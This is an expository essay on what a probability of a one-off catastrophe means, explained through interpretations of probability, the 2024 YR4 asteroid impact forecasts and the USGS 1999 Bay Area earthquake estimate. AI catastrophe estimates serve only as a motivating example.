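# What a probability of a one-off catastrophe means, and what it is a distribution over

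## What a probability can describe

People attach probabilities to disasters that can happen at most once. Astronomers publish them for the impact of a particular asteroid, and engineers for the meltdown of a particular reactor. AI researchers and forecasters estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An insurer can estimate a probability of death by counting deaths in a large group of similar people, but there is no comparable set of cases for human extinction.

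An AI catastrophe will either happen this century or not, so the 10% in "there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century" cannot simply describe what will happen. Philosophers have proposed that a probability describes how often something happens in a series of cases, a physical tendency, a person's degree of belief, or how strongly the evidence supports a claim. It might also describe a considered credence, which is a person's guess at what she would believe after more thought.

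### Weights on possibilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) presents the usual mathematics of probability, which goes back to axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. It starts with a set of possibilities, called the outcome space. A probability function assigns a number to every part of that set, under three rules: no number is below 0, the whole set gets 1, and the combination of two non-overlapping parts gets the sum of their numbers. For one throw of a die, the outcome space is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. If each face gets 1/6, "even" gets 3/6, and "odd or less than 4" gets 4/6 because 1, 2, 3 and 5 satisfy it.

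Assigning probabilities is like spreading a total weight of 1 over the possibilities. The axioms require the weights to add up consistently, but the only values they fix are 1 for the whole space and 0 for the empty set.

The coarsest outcome space for a catastrophe has two members, yes and no. A person who says 10% puts 0.1 on yes and 0.9 on no. This is a probability distribution, but it contains no information beyond the 10%. The same is true of a die if we list only "six" and "not six", with weights 1/6 and 5/6. To explain why six gets 1/6, we have to list all six faces and give a reason for weighting them equally. The informative question about a 10% chance of catastrophe is likewise how the probability is divided among more specific possibilities. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis takes the most specific possibilities to be possible worlds,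 which are complete ways for everything to go. A proposition such as "AI causes a catastrophe this century" is then a set of worlds, and its probability is the total weight of the worlds in that set.

One old proposal is to make the weights equal. Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are equally uncertain of each. This works for dice, but elsewhere the answer depends on how one describes the cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. Equal weight over lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot. But the faces of these cubes have areas between 0 and 1 square foot, and a side under half a foot means a face under a quarter of a square foot, so equal weight over areas gives 1/4.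 Equal weight over volumes gives 1/8.

The same problem arises in a cruder form with catastrophes. Someone who lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and assigns them equal probability gets a 50% chance of catastrophe. Someone who splits "no catastrophe" into "AI progress stalls" and "people keep control", then weights all three outcomes equally, gets 33%, even though both people have the same information about AI. Listing the possibilities does not determine their probabilities, and the main interpretations of probability differ over where those probabilities come from.

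### Frequencies and physical chances

John Venn, writing in 1876, identified a probability with a frequency, meaning the share of cases in some actual group in which a thing occurs, such as the share of boys among births. The group is called the reference class. This definition gives extreme probabilities when the group is very small. Even a fair coin, if tossed only once, has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1. Human history also happens only once. If probability is frequency in the one actual twenty-first century, the probability of an AI catastrophe in it is 0 or 1, and an estimate of 10% must be wrong.

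Richard von Mises, the mathematician who worked out the frequency theory most fully, replaced the actual group with a "collective", an imaginary infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions. The frequency of each outcome settles down to a limit, and that limit stays the same in any infinite subsequence selected by a rule that uses only earlier outcomes. The second condition is meant to capture randomness, in the sense that no betting system can beat the sequence. Broad (1937) pointed out in a review that "probability" then has a meaning only in reference to such collectives. Von Mises accepted that this rules out probabilities for single events, and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". On this view, the probability that humanity suffers a catastrophe this century has no meaning either, because it also concerns a single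 case.

Von Mises's view is consistent, but it rules out many uses of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it rules out more than he acknowledged, because a million people are not an infinite sequence either, and nor is any other group that will ever exist. In the closing pages of *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises conceded that death statistics do not directly form collectives and that he had to find ways of reducing them to statistics that do.

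Interpreting the 10% as the share of imagined reruns of the century that end in catastrophe raises two problems. Lewis objected to this kind of interpretation because there is no single sequence of results that would come out if somebody repeated a toss forever. Countless sequences might come out, with every possible frequency among them, so one already needs a probability for the single run to say that 10% is the frequency to expect. One also has to decide what stays fixed between runs. If everything does, down to the last particle, and the laws of physics are deterministic, every run ends the same way and the frequency is again 0 or 1.

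Karl Popper wanted single-case probabilities because quantum mechanics seems to contain them, for instance in the statement that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that such a probability is a propensity, a disposition of the whole physical set-up. At first he meant a disposition to produce certain frequencies in the long run. Later he and other philosophers, such as Ronald Giere, allowed a propensity to produce one result on one occasion. The more common name today is objective chance, a probability that belongs to the physical set-up and does not depend on what anyone believes.

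Chances in this sense change over time. Lewis imagined a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% when she enters, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% at 11:45. At 11:49 she arrives, and from then on the chance is 100%. If there is an objective chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, it will presumably change from year to year, and in 2100 it will be 0% or 100%.

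Philosophers disagree about whether such a chance exists. Donald Gillies, who prefers the long-run version, complained that nobody can test a statement about a single-case propensity. Lewis held that chances between 0 and 1 cannot exist in a deterministic world, while Barry Loewer has argued that they can, because a probability distribution over the initial conditions may belong to the best scientific theory of such a world. Even if a chance of catastrophe exists, nobody can derive it the way physicists derive an atom's chance of decay, because no comparably well-tested law covers what governments and companies will do with AI. A person who says 10% may hope to be near the objective chance, but she has not measured it.

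### Credences and the Dutch book

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti soon after him, took probability to be a degree of belief, or credence. On this reading, a one-off event can have a probability because a person can be more or less confident that it will happen, and the 10% is a measure of the speaker's confidence.

De Finetti made degrees of belief measurable by tying them to bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. If a person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 10 cents, her credence in the event is 0.1. This method is awkward for the end of the world, because the winner would have no use for the money. A man in Britain made such a bet around the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds if the world had ended. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach avoid the problem by asking which price the person thinks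 is *fair* to both sides, whether or not she would ever trade at it.

The best-known argument that such prices should obey Kolmogorov's axioms is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and also 0.51 in its negation. For each, she will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is true. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one pays out, so she loses two cents whatever the facts are. Credences that add up to less than 1 also expose her to a guaranteed loss. If she gives an AI catastrophe 0.10 and its absence 0.85, she will sell the two tickets for 95 cents in total and owe the buyer $1. She avoids both kinds of loss only if the two credences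 add up to exactly 1.

John Kemeny completed the argument in 1955 by proving the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against someone whose credences obey the axioms. Without the converse, everybody might be exploitable, and losing money wouldn't indicate a fault in their credences.

Ramsey mentioned the danger of a Dutch book only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch book arguments, philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show and whether a cogent version of the argument exists. The argument also assumes that a person has exactly one fair price for every ticket. She may instead have a range of acceptable prices, and some theorists represent her beliefs with a set of probability functions, called an imprecise probability, rather than a single function.

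The largest gap is that coherence doesn't settle which number to choose. A credence of 0.1 in catastrophe and 0.9 in its absence is coherent, and so is the reverse. De Finetti's followers add that someone who becomes certain of some evidence E should adopt the credences she previously had conditional on E. This rule constrains how opinions change but hardly constrains where they start. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person could satisfy all these requirements and still be certain that some particular sentence rules the universe. If 10% is only a report of one person's confidence, it can be insincere or fail to fit her other credences, but it is hard to see how it could be mistaken about the world.

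In 1921 John Maynard Keynes treated probability as a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, one that holds whatever anyone believes. Timothy Williamson, who has defended a modern version, points out that present evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis even if everyone is irrationally certain of it. It may also count against a proposed law of nature whose objective chance of being true is 1. So evidential probability differs from both credence and chance. On this reading, "10%" is a claim about how strongly the available evidence supports the hypothesis that an AI catastrophe will happen, and if two experts with the same evidence say 1% and 50%, at least one of them is mistaken.

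This reading fits how people argue about such numbers better than the purely personal reading does, but the relation is hard to find. Ramsey said that he could not perceive Keynes's probability relations and noted that other people disagreed about them. Williamson declines to give any procedure for measuring evidential probability because he thinks a vague but powerful notion is sometimes good enough to theorize with. He may be right, but such a notion does not help anyone choose between 1% and 50%.

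### Which cases to count

In practice, most people who need a probability return to frequencies by looking for similar cases. Ramsey did this too when he asked which degrees of belief are reasonable. He wrote that if someone habitually judges toadstools by colour, their best degree of belief that a yellow one is unwholesome will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. But toadstools also differ in size and in where they grow, and the proportion among large yellow toadstools in beech woods may be quite different.

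The reference class problem is that one thing belongs to many classes, the frequency of an outcome varies between them, and the frequencies don't determine which class is right. The standard example is a person's probability of living to 80, which differs depending on whether the class is men, non-smokers or male non-smokers. Narrowing the class until it fits the case perfectly does not help, because it then has only one member. The candidate classes for an AI catastrophe differ much more. They include new technologies, species that met a more capable competitor, and past predictions of doom. There is some reason to use each, and their frequencies of disaster range from very low to high.

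Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations all face variants of the reference class problem, which philosophers had long treated as a defect of frequentism alone. In a dispute about medical evidence, for example, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors could avoid the problem by reading a probability for an individual patient as a credence. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this misses the real problem, since the doctor still has to decide which objective facts about the patient should bear on the credence.

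More data of the usual kind would not settle the individual case either. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a paper on statistical and machine-learning predictions, argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. A forecast of human extinction is a prediction about a single case.

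### From chance to credence

Lewis thought that people have firm opinions about how credence and chance fit together, even if they cannot say what chance is. He put them into a rule that he called the Principal Principle. Let C be any reasonable set of initial credences, X the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is *x*, and E any other evidence that is admissible at that time. Then

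C(A | X and E) = *x*,

where the upright bar means "given". In words: if you are sure that the chance is 10%, and you have no inside information about the outcome, be 10% confident.

Lewis explained the condition about evidence with a coin due to be tossed at noon. You are certain that the chance of heads is 50%. You then hear that the coin's centre of mass is off and that 86 of its last 100 tosses came up heads. If you are still certain about the chance, your credence in heads should stay at 50%, because such evidence bears on the outcome only through the chance. In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. Your credence should now be close to 100%, although you still think that the chance just before noon was 50%. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*,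 objected that there is no agreement on which evidence is admissible, so the content of the principle is itself unsettled. This worry is less pressing for future events, because nobody has witnessed them yet.

The principle separates two kinds of uncertainty. Before the noon toss, a person who knows that the chance is 50% has no further fact to look up. Her uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that she attributes it to randomness in the process itself. After the toss, while a hand covers the coin, her uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from missing knowledge, and lifting the hand removes it. Lewis called the aleatory kind "resilient" because new evidence will not remove it.

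Whether uncertainty about an event counts as chance or as epistemic depends on one's physics. Lewis took an ordinary coin toss to be a true chance process, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break at random. Someone who believes that the coin's motion follows exactly from the way it leaves the thumb will call all the uncertainty epistemic, before the toss as well as after it. Most real cases involve both kinds, and a person is unsure of the outcome partly because she is unsure of the chance.

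For that situation there is a formula. List the hypotheses about the chance, give each a weight *w*ᵢ according to how strongly you believe it, and write *p*ᵢ for the chance of the event if that hypothesis is true. The credence in the event is then the weighted average:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, or *p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ for short.

In Lewis's example, your credence is 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62. This 62% is only your credence, since none of the three hypotheses gives heads a 62% chance. Lewis avoided the phrase "second-order probability" because it suggests one kind of probability applied to itself, whereas here the weights are credences and the values being averaged are chances.

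People with very different beliefs can therefore give the same 10% probability. One person is certain that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Another thinks that the outcome is already decided by how hard it is to control advanced AI, and puts 0.1 on "so hard that catastrophe is certain" and 0.9 on "easy enough that catastrophe is impossible". Her average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, which is also 10%. Research on controlling AI could move her credence to nearly 0 or nearly 100%, but it would not change the first person's credence as long as that person stays certain of the chance.

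### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a friend has a coin whose bias *b*, the chance that it lands heads on any one toss, could be anything from 0 to 1, and you spread your weight evenly over those values. The averaging formula, with an integral in place of the sum, gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. The friend tosses the coin three times and gets three heads. What is the probability that the fourth toss is also heads?

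A coin of bias *b* gives three heads in a row with probability *b*³, so each value of *b* now keeps weight in proportion to *b*³. The run has probability 0.729 for a coin with a bias of 0.9 and 0.027 for a coin with a bias of 0.3, so the weight on 0.9 rises by a factor of 27 relative to the weight on 0.3. Multiplying by 4 brings the total weight back to 1, so the new weights follow the curve 4*b*³. The probability of a fourth head is the average of *b* under those weights, which is the integral of *b* × 4*b*³ from 0 to 1, or 80%.

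Laplace's general rule is that after N successes and no failures, the probability of another success is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For a coin, the probability of heads on the next toss therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 over the first three heads.

A coin that you know for certain has a bias of 0.8 has an 80% probability of heads, the same as this coin has now. If the next toss of each lands tails, your probability for the known coin stays at 80%, but for this coin it falls to the new average of 4/6, or about 67%. Someone who remembered only the 80%, not the curve, could not work out how much to change it.

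The 80% also depends on starting with an even spread, which, as the cubes showed, is a poor way to represent pure ignorance. Most coins are nearly fair, and a person who takes that into account will move less from 50% after seeing three heads. Rudolf Carnap devised a family of rules, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a parameter λ sets how slowly one learns. After three heads in three tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + λ/2)/(3 + λ), which is Laplace's 80% when λ = 2 and about 57% when λ = 20. Carnap found no purely logical reason to prefer one value of λ. With a coin the choice hardly matters in the end, because the friend can keep tossing, and after a few hundred tosses people who started with different values will nearly agree.

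Nobody can keep running trials on humanity as they can with a coin. If each past century of *Homo sapiens* counts as a trial that the species survived, there have been roughly 3,000 trials. Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of 1/(N + 2) after N survived trials, then puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1/3,002, or about 0.03%. If only centuries in which people shared the planet with machines more capable than themselves count, there have been none, and the rule gives 50%. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance, which is reasonable for tosses of one coin but hard to justify for centuries in either count.

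## An asteroid impact: probability over possible orbits

Astronomers can estimate the probability that a particular asteroid will hit Earth without treating the event as a trial in a series. One example is 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that astronomers discovered with a survey telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. It orbits the Sun every four years, and early calculations did not rule out a collision on 22 December 2032.

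*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review written at NASA, gives the first estimates of that probability as about 0.05%. The figure passed 1% on 27 January 2025 and reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations lowered it to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. By 24 February it was 0.004%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*.

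The Moon stayed in the range of possible positions as Earth dropped out of it. The probability of a lunar impact on the same date was 0.8% around 19 February 2025, 1.7% on 24 February and 4.3% by the middle of the year, when the asteroid had become too faint for telescopes on the ground. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed it on two days, and the new observations ruled out a lunar impact. NASA (2026) expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km from the lunar surface, and attributes the revised forecast to better precision rather than to a change in the asteroid's path.

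### Fitting an orbit

Six numbers determine an asteroid's orbit. Three give its position at some moment and three give its velocity, and from these astronomers can use the laws of gravity to calculate its position at any other time. They cannot measure these numbers directly. A photograph shows only the asteroid's direction, which they work out by comparing its place in the image with those of stars whose positions they know.

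These measurements contain small errors. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the measurements from January 2025 had errors of 0.1 arcseconds or less (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The earliest image, from Christmas Day, shows a long, faint trail instead of a dot, and its error along the direction of motion was 1.6 arcseconds.

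To find the orbit that fits best, astronomers use weighted least squares, a method that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Vavilov, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting*, set it out. Take a trial orbit *X* and calculate the direction *f*(*t*ᵢ, *X*) in which the asteroid should have appeared at the time *t*ᵢ of each photograph. Subtract that from the measured direction *y*ᵢ, square the difference, multiply by a weight *w*ᵢ, and add up the results:

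*S*(*X*) = Σ *w*ᵢ [*y*ᵢ − *f*(*t*ᵢ, *X*)]², with *w*ᵢ = 1/σᵢ².

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in that measurement. A measurement with a σᵢ of 1.6 arcseconds therefore gets 1/256 of the weight of one with a σᵢ of 0.1 arcseconds. A computer then adjusts the six numbers until *S* is as small as possible.

Many other orbits fit the photographs almost as well as the best one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that an orbit *X* would produce the actual measurements is proportional to e^(−*S*(*X*)/2). An orbit whose *S* is 9 higher than the minimum gets about 1/90 of the weight of the best orbit. This is the same step as with the coin of unknown bias, except that the starting weights hardly matter here, because a few weeks of photographs leave such a narrow range of possible orbits that almost any smooth starting distribution is nearly even across it.

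### Counting the orbits that hit

The remaining step is to find how much of the weight lies on orbits that end in a collision. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for the Moon in *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, using the data available in mid-2025. They drew 10,000 orbits at random, with better-fitting orbits more likely to be drawn, and simulated each one to December 2032 under the gravity of the Sun, the Moon and the planets. In 426 of the 10,000 runs, the asteroid hit the Moon, so the probability was 4.26%. A separate simulation in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) produced 410 hits and a probability of 4.1%, with a margin of 0.2 percentage points. The two results differ by about as much as one would expect from random draws.

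The share of hits is a good estimate of the probability because orbits are drawn in proportion to their weights. If the orbits that lead to the Moon have 4% of the total weight, they will make up about 4% of the draws. In the averaging formula *p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ is 1 for an orbit that leads to a collision and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total weight of the colliding orbits.

Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* (2025) explains an impact probability of 1% as a hit in 1 of 100 cases. The cases are calculated orbits for a single asteroid, whose actual path is almost entirely determined. Astronomers cannot yet predict the Yarkovsky effect, a slight push that an asteroid gets from the heat it radiates. But de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, calculated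 that it adds only 5% to the remaining uncertainty about 2024 YR4's position in 2032. Nearly all the uncertainty in February 2025 was therefore epistemic. If there was an objective chance of an Earth impact then, it was already close to zero when the published probability was 3.1%.

Sometimes the missing information is already in an archive. In late 2004, the impact probability for the much larger asteroid Apophis reached almost 3%. Micheli and colleagues recount that within days astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery, which ruled out the impact. *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that a search of old sky surveys found several images from 2016 that may show 2024 YR4, eight years before its discovery.

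Astronomers knew the plane of 2024 YR4's orbit well, so almost all the uncertainty about its position on 22 December 2032 was in how far along the orbit it would be. De Wit and colleagues give its position on that date as a single coordinate in kilometres. Before Webb's new photographs, the best estimate was −269,000, with a standard deviation of 23,000, and a lunar impact required a value between −260,500 and −257,870. A bell curve with that centre and width has about 4.2% of its area in that window, which agrees with the counts of imaginary asteroids. With the photographs, the estimate became −280,610, with a standard deviation of 720, which puts the nearest edge of the window almost 28 standard deviations away.

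The new estimate differs from the old one by only half of the old estimate's standard deviation. So the photographs gave no reason to think the 4.3% had been miscalculated, even though the asteroid will miss the Moon.

### Why the number rose before it collapsed

On 18 February 2025, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) put the probability of an Earth impact at 2.8% and described the rise as an expected result of better data. As astronomers narrow down where the asteroid could be, Earth takes up a larger fraction of the remaining region. Once Earth is outside that region, the probability quickly drops to zero.

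Suppose that an asteroid is equally likely to pass through any of 99 slots, and Earth occupies one of them. The probability of an impact is 1/99. New observations then show which block of 33 slots the asteroid is heading for. With probability 1/3, it is the block that contains Earth, and the probability of an impact rises to 1/33. With probability 2/3, it is another block, and the probability of an impact falls to 0. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 1/3 × 1/33 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/99, the same as before the observations.

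Suppose there are 99 such asteroids, one heading for each slot. After the first round of observations, 33 of them have an impact probability of 1/33. If a second round narrows the range to 11 slots, 11 asteroids reach 1/11. A final round shows that one of these will hit Earth and the other ten will miss. The impact probability for all ten rose until the final round, so a rising probability is normal for an asteroid that comes close and misses.

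The average stays the same in every case of this kind. Let H be the proposition that the asteroid hits Earth, and let E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ be the possible results of tomorrow's observations, exactly one of which will occur. The possibilities in which H is true divide up among those results, so

P(H) = P(H and E₁) + P(H and E₂) + … + P(H and Eₙ).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and Eᵢ) = P(Eᵢ) × P(H | Eᵢ). Therefore

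P(H) = Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(H | Eᵢ).

An astronomer who learns Eᵢ, and changes her mind only as that evidence requires, will have the credence P(H | Eᵢ) tomorrow. The right-hand side is then the average of her possible credences tomorrow, weighted by how probable she finds each of them today. Her credence today equals the expected value of her credence tomorrow. (Philosophers discuss a related requirement called the reflection principle.)

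ESA's remark that the rise was expected is consistent with this rule, because a rise can be likely as long as a larger fall is possible. A probability of 1% might have a 10/11 chance of growing to 1.1% and a 1/11 chance of dropping to 0, and the average is still 1%. If astronomers had been sure that the number would be higher tomorrow, they should have raised it at once.

The rule also limits how likely a big rise can be. Suppose the impact probability has a chance *q* of ever reaching 1%. If it does, an impact is then at least 1% likely, so today's probability must be at least *q* × 1%. An asteroid with a 0.5% impact probability today therefore has at most an even chance of ever reaching 1%, and one that starts at 0.05% has at most a 1 in 62 chance of reaching 3.1%.

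This bound casts some doubt on an early figure for 2024 YR4. In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a set of slides for a February 2025 meeting, Farnocchia (2025) noted that the estimate was about 0.5% on 21 January, and that specialists who met the next day thought it likely to rise above 1%. If "likely" meant more than 50%, either they were too confident of a rise or the 0.5% was too low. It may well have been too low, since their meeting was about differences in how the calculating centres weighted the data and rejected outliers.

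Farnocchia, who works on impact hazards at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also simulated how the impact probability might change with future measurements, assuming they had errors of 0.05 arcseconds. In the worst case the probability rose above 20%, but he thought it would probably fall below 0.1%. Moonlight then interrupted observations from 9 to 15 February. The measurements that brought the probability down came in the second half of the month, mostly from some of the largest telescopes on Earth.

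### How often asteroids hit

Farnocchia's slides also include the probability that any asteroid of this size hits Earth in a given year. It is about 0.02%, or one impact every 5,000 years on average. Smaller asteroids hit more often, and 10-metre objects do so roughly once a decade on average, according to de Wit and colleagues.

Such a frequency gives the probability that *some* asteroid of a given size will hit Earth in a given year. It would have been a reasonable basis for a forecast about 2032 before anyone discovered 2024 YR4. It does not show whether 2024 YR4 itself will hit. Measurements of that asteroid's position are far better evidence about that than its size is, so the reference class problem causes little trouble here.

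The two kinds of probability must still be consistent. Any asteroid that astronomers track all the way to an impact must pass 1% on the way to 100%. If 1% warnings are accurate, about 100 asteroids will reach that level for every one that hits. One impact every 5,000 years therefore implies one such warning every 50 years, the rate Farnocchia gave. Borzych counts two asteroids that reached this alert level in the past 25 years, Apophis and 2024 YR4. That is more than the calculation predicts, but two cases are too few to show that the warnings are exaggerated.

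### What could show the number to be wrong

A miss in 2032 would not show that the 3.1% estimate for 2024 YR4 was a mistake, because the same estimate gave a miss a probability of 96.9%. A critic has to examine the calculation, which in this case other people can repeat. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) describes how three centres, one in California and two in Italy, process the measurements independently. Their first estimates were within 20% of one another. They use the same well-tested physics, and each new photograph tests their predictions of where the asteroid will appear.

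The sizes of the measurement errors are less certain than the physics. Vavilov and colleagues recalculated the probability of an Earth impact from measurements made up to 19 February 2025. They got 2.8% with conventional error estimates and 0.01% when they estimated the errors from the scatter in the measurements. Both calculations discarded measurements far from the fitted orbit. Keeping those measurements gave 3.2% with the conventional errors and 5.1% with the errors estimated from scatter. The highest and lowest of these four results differ by a factor of about 450, although all four calculations use the same laws of motion and start from the same observations.

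With the outliers discarded, the new error estimates gave orbits that predicted later observations better in seven of ten tests. This is some evidence that the published 3.1% was too high, but not decisive evidence, because the answer depended heavily on which measurements were discarded. The dispute no longer matters for Earth, because both methods rule out an impact in 2032 when applied to the full set of observations.

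Disagreements about whether an asteroid will hit also end by a known date. We will know on 22 December 2032 whether 2024 YR4 has hit anything, and good enough photographs can settle the question years earlier. Someone who doubted the 4.3% probability of a Moon impact in the summer of 2025 had to wait only until February 2026 to learn whether the asteroid would hit it.

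## A San Francisco Bay earthquake: probability inside a model

Geologists cannot track an approaching earthquake as astronomers track an asteroid, because stress builds up on a fault kilometres underground, where nobody can measure it directly, and scientists disagree about what triggers the slip. In October 1999 the US Geological Survey (USGS) nevertheless estimated the probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030 at 0.70 ± 0.1.

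USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* (1999) describes the method. A working group of more than 100 members (USGS, *Calculating the Earthquake Odds*) first estimated how often the region's faults rupture in the long run, then worked out how likely a rupture was in the 30 years from 2000.

### From faults to rates

The Pacific Plate slides past the North American Plate at about 39 millimetres a year across the Bay region. Most of this movement happens in sudden slips on a few faults. Geologists estimate a fault's average speed by dating stream channels it has cut and shifted.

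The group divided seven faults into 19 segments. A segment is the shortest stretch of fault they thought could repeatedly produce large earthquakes, but neighbouring segments can also rupture together. The Hayward–Rodgers Creek fault, for example, has three segments in a row, which can rupture singly, as either adjacent pair, or all at once, making six possible earthquake sources. The seven faults had 38 such sources, and the group added six more for earthquakes of a known size but unknown position along a fault.

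An earthquake's magnitude depends on the area of fault that breaks. One published formula is M = 3.98 + 1.02 log *A*, where M is the magnitude and *A* the area in square kilometres. It gives a magnitude of about 6.8 for a rupture of 600 square kilometres. The group combined three relations between magnitude and area, because the usual one gave values too low for large Californian earthquakes.

The earthquake rates depend on how far the plates move, because over thousands of years a fault segment has to slip the same distance. If a segment slips 10 millimetres a year on average, and each earthquake moves it 2 metres, it must have an earthquake every 200 years on average. The experts also had to judge how much of the slip happens as creep, which is slow movement without earthquakes, and how often segments break together.

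Where the evidence allowed several answers, the group kept the alternatives and gave each a weight. These alternatives form a logic tree, in which each fork is a choice and each complete path is a model. A computer built regional models by sampling randomly from the alternatives. The group discarded the roughly 40% whose total slip did not match the measured plate motion of 36 to 43 millimetres a year, and kept 2,000.

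### From rates to a 30-year probability

The simplest way to turn a rate into a probability is to assume that earthquakes occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of at least one in *T* years is then

P = 1 − e^(−λ*T*).

If earthquakes occur at a constant average rate of 0.04 a year, the probability of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−1.2), or 70%. But a constant rate makes an earthquake just as likely the day after a rupture as two centuries later. The group preferred models in which stress has to build up again before the next earthquake.

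In one of these, the Brownian Passage Time model, stress rises steadily with small random disturbances until it reaches a threshold, and the earthquake resets it. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the gap between two ruptures is shorter than *t* years. If *t* years have already passed since the last one, the probability of a rupture in the next 30 is

[*F*(*t* + 30) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)].

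A third model also uses the size of the last earthquake, since a larger slip takes longer to make up. In 1868 the southern Hayward segment slipped 1.9 metres on average, and the fault moves about 9 millimetres a year. Dividing the slip by this rate, as an earlier working group did in 1990, gives 211 years and puts the next rupture around 2079. The 1999 group instead calculated stress and spread the probability over a range of dates. It also allowed for the effect of one fault on another. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake delayed the next rupture on one nearby segment of the San Andreas fault by 60 years and brought it forward on another by 5.

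Fifteen scientists then weighted the three models for each segment. The weighted probabilities of at least one large earthquake were 0.32 for the Hayward–Rodgers Creek fault, 0.29 for the San Andreas and San Gregorio faults together, about 0.30 for the Calaveras fault and its eastern neighbours, and 0.09 for faults outside the model. If these four are independent, the probability of no large earthquake is 0.68 × 0.71 × 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.31. The probability of at least one is therefore 0.69, which matches the published 0.70 apart from rounding.

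### Freedman and Stark's objections

In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2003), the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark concluded that no standard interpretation of probability applies to 0.7 ± 0.1. Stark repeated the objections at greater length in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022).

Treating cases as equally likely requires a symmetry like that of a die, which faults don't have. Counting the 2,000 simulated models as equally likely cases only reproduces the weights that experts chose, because the computer used those weights to generate the models.

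The frequency interpretation needs repeated trials, but the years from 2000 to 2030 happen only once. Counting past earthquakes does not help much, because the resulting probability depends on the period chosen. The working group's summary lists four major and destructive earthquakes from 1838 to 1989. Four in the 162 years to 1999, at a constant rate, would give a 52% probability of at least one in 30 years. The group's estimate of 0.08 large earthquakes a year for 1878 to 1905 would give 91%.

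Stark also denies that a past rate is a probability. Suppose that one person in a group of 100 is named Philip. The rate is 1%, but it would be silly to ask for the chance that Philip is you. Now suppose that one person in the group will die next year. If that is because somebody is going to shoot the tallest member, Stark argues, the death involves no more chance than the name does. You have a 1% chance of being the victim only if the victim is picked by lot.

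This is a good argument against inferring a physical chance from a rate. It does not rule out a credence, because a member who doesn't know how tall the others are can reasonably be 1% confident of being the victim. Freedman and Stark also considered degrees of belief. Stark objects that using them changes the subject from physics to psychology. He writes that combining them with measurements treats thinking hard about an object's weight as equivalent to weighing it.

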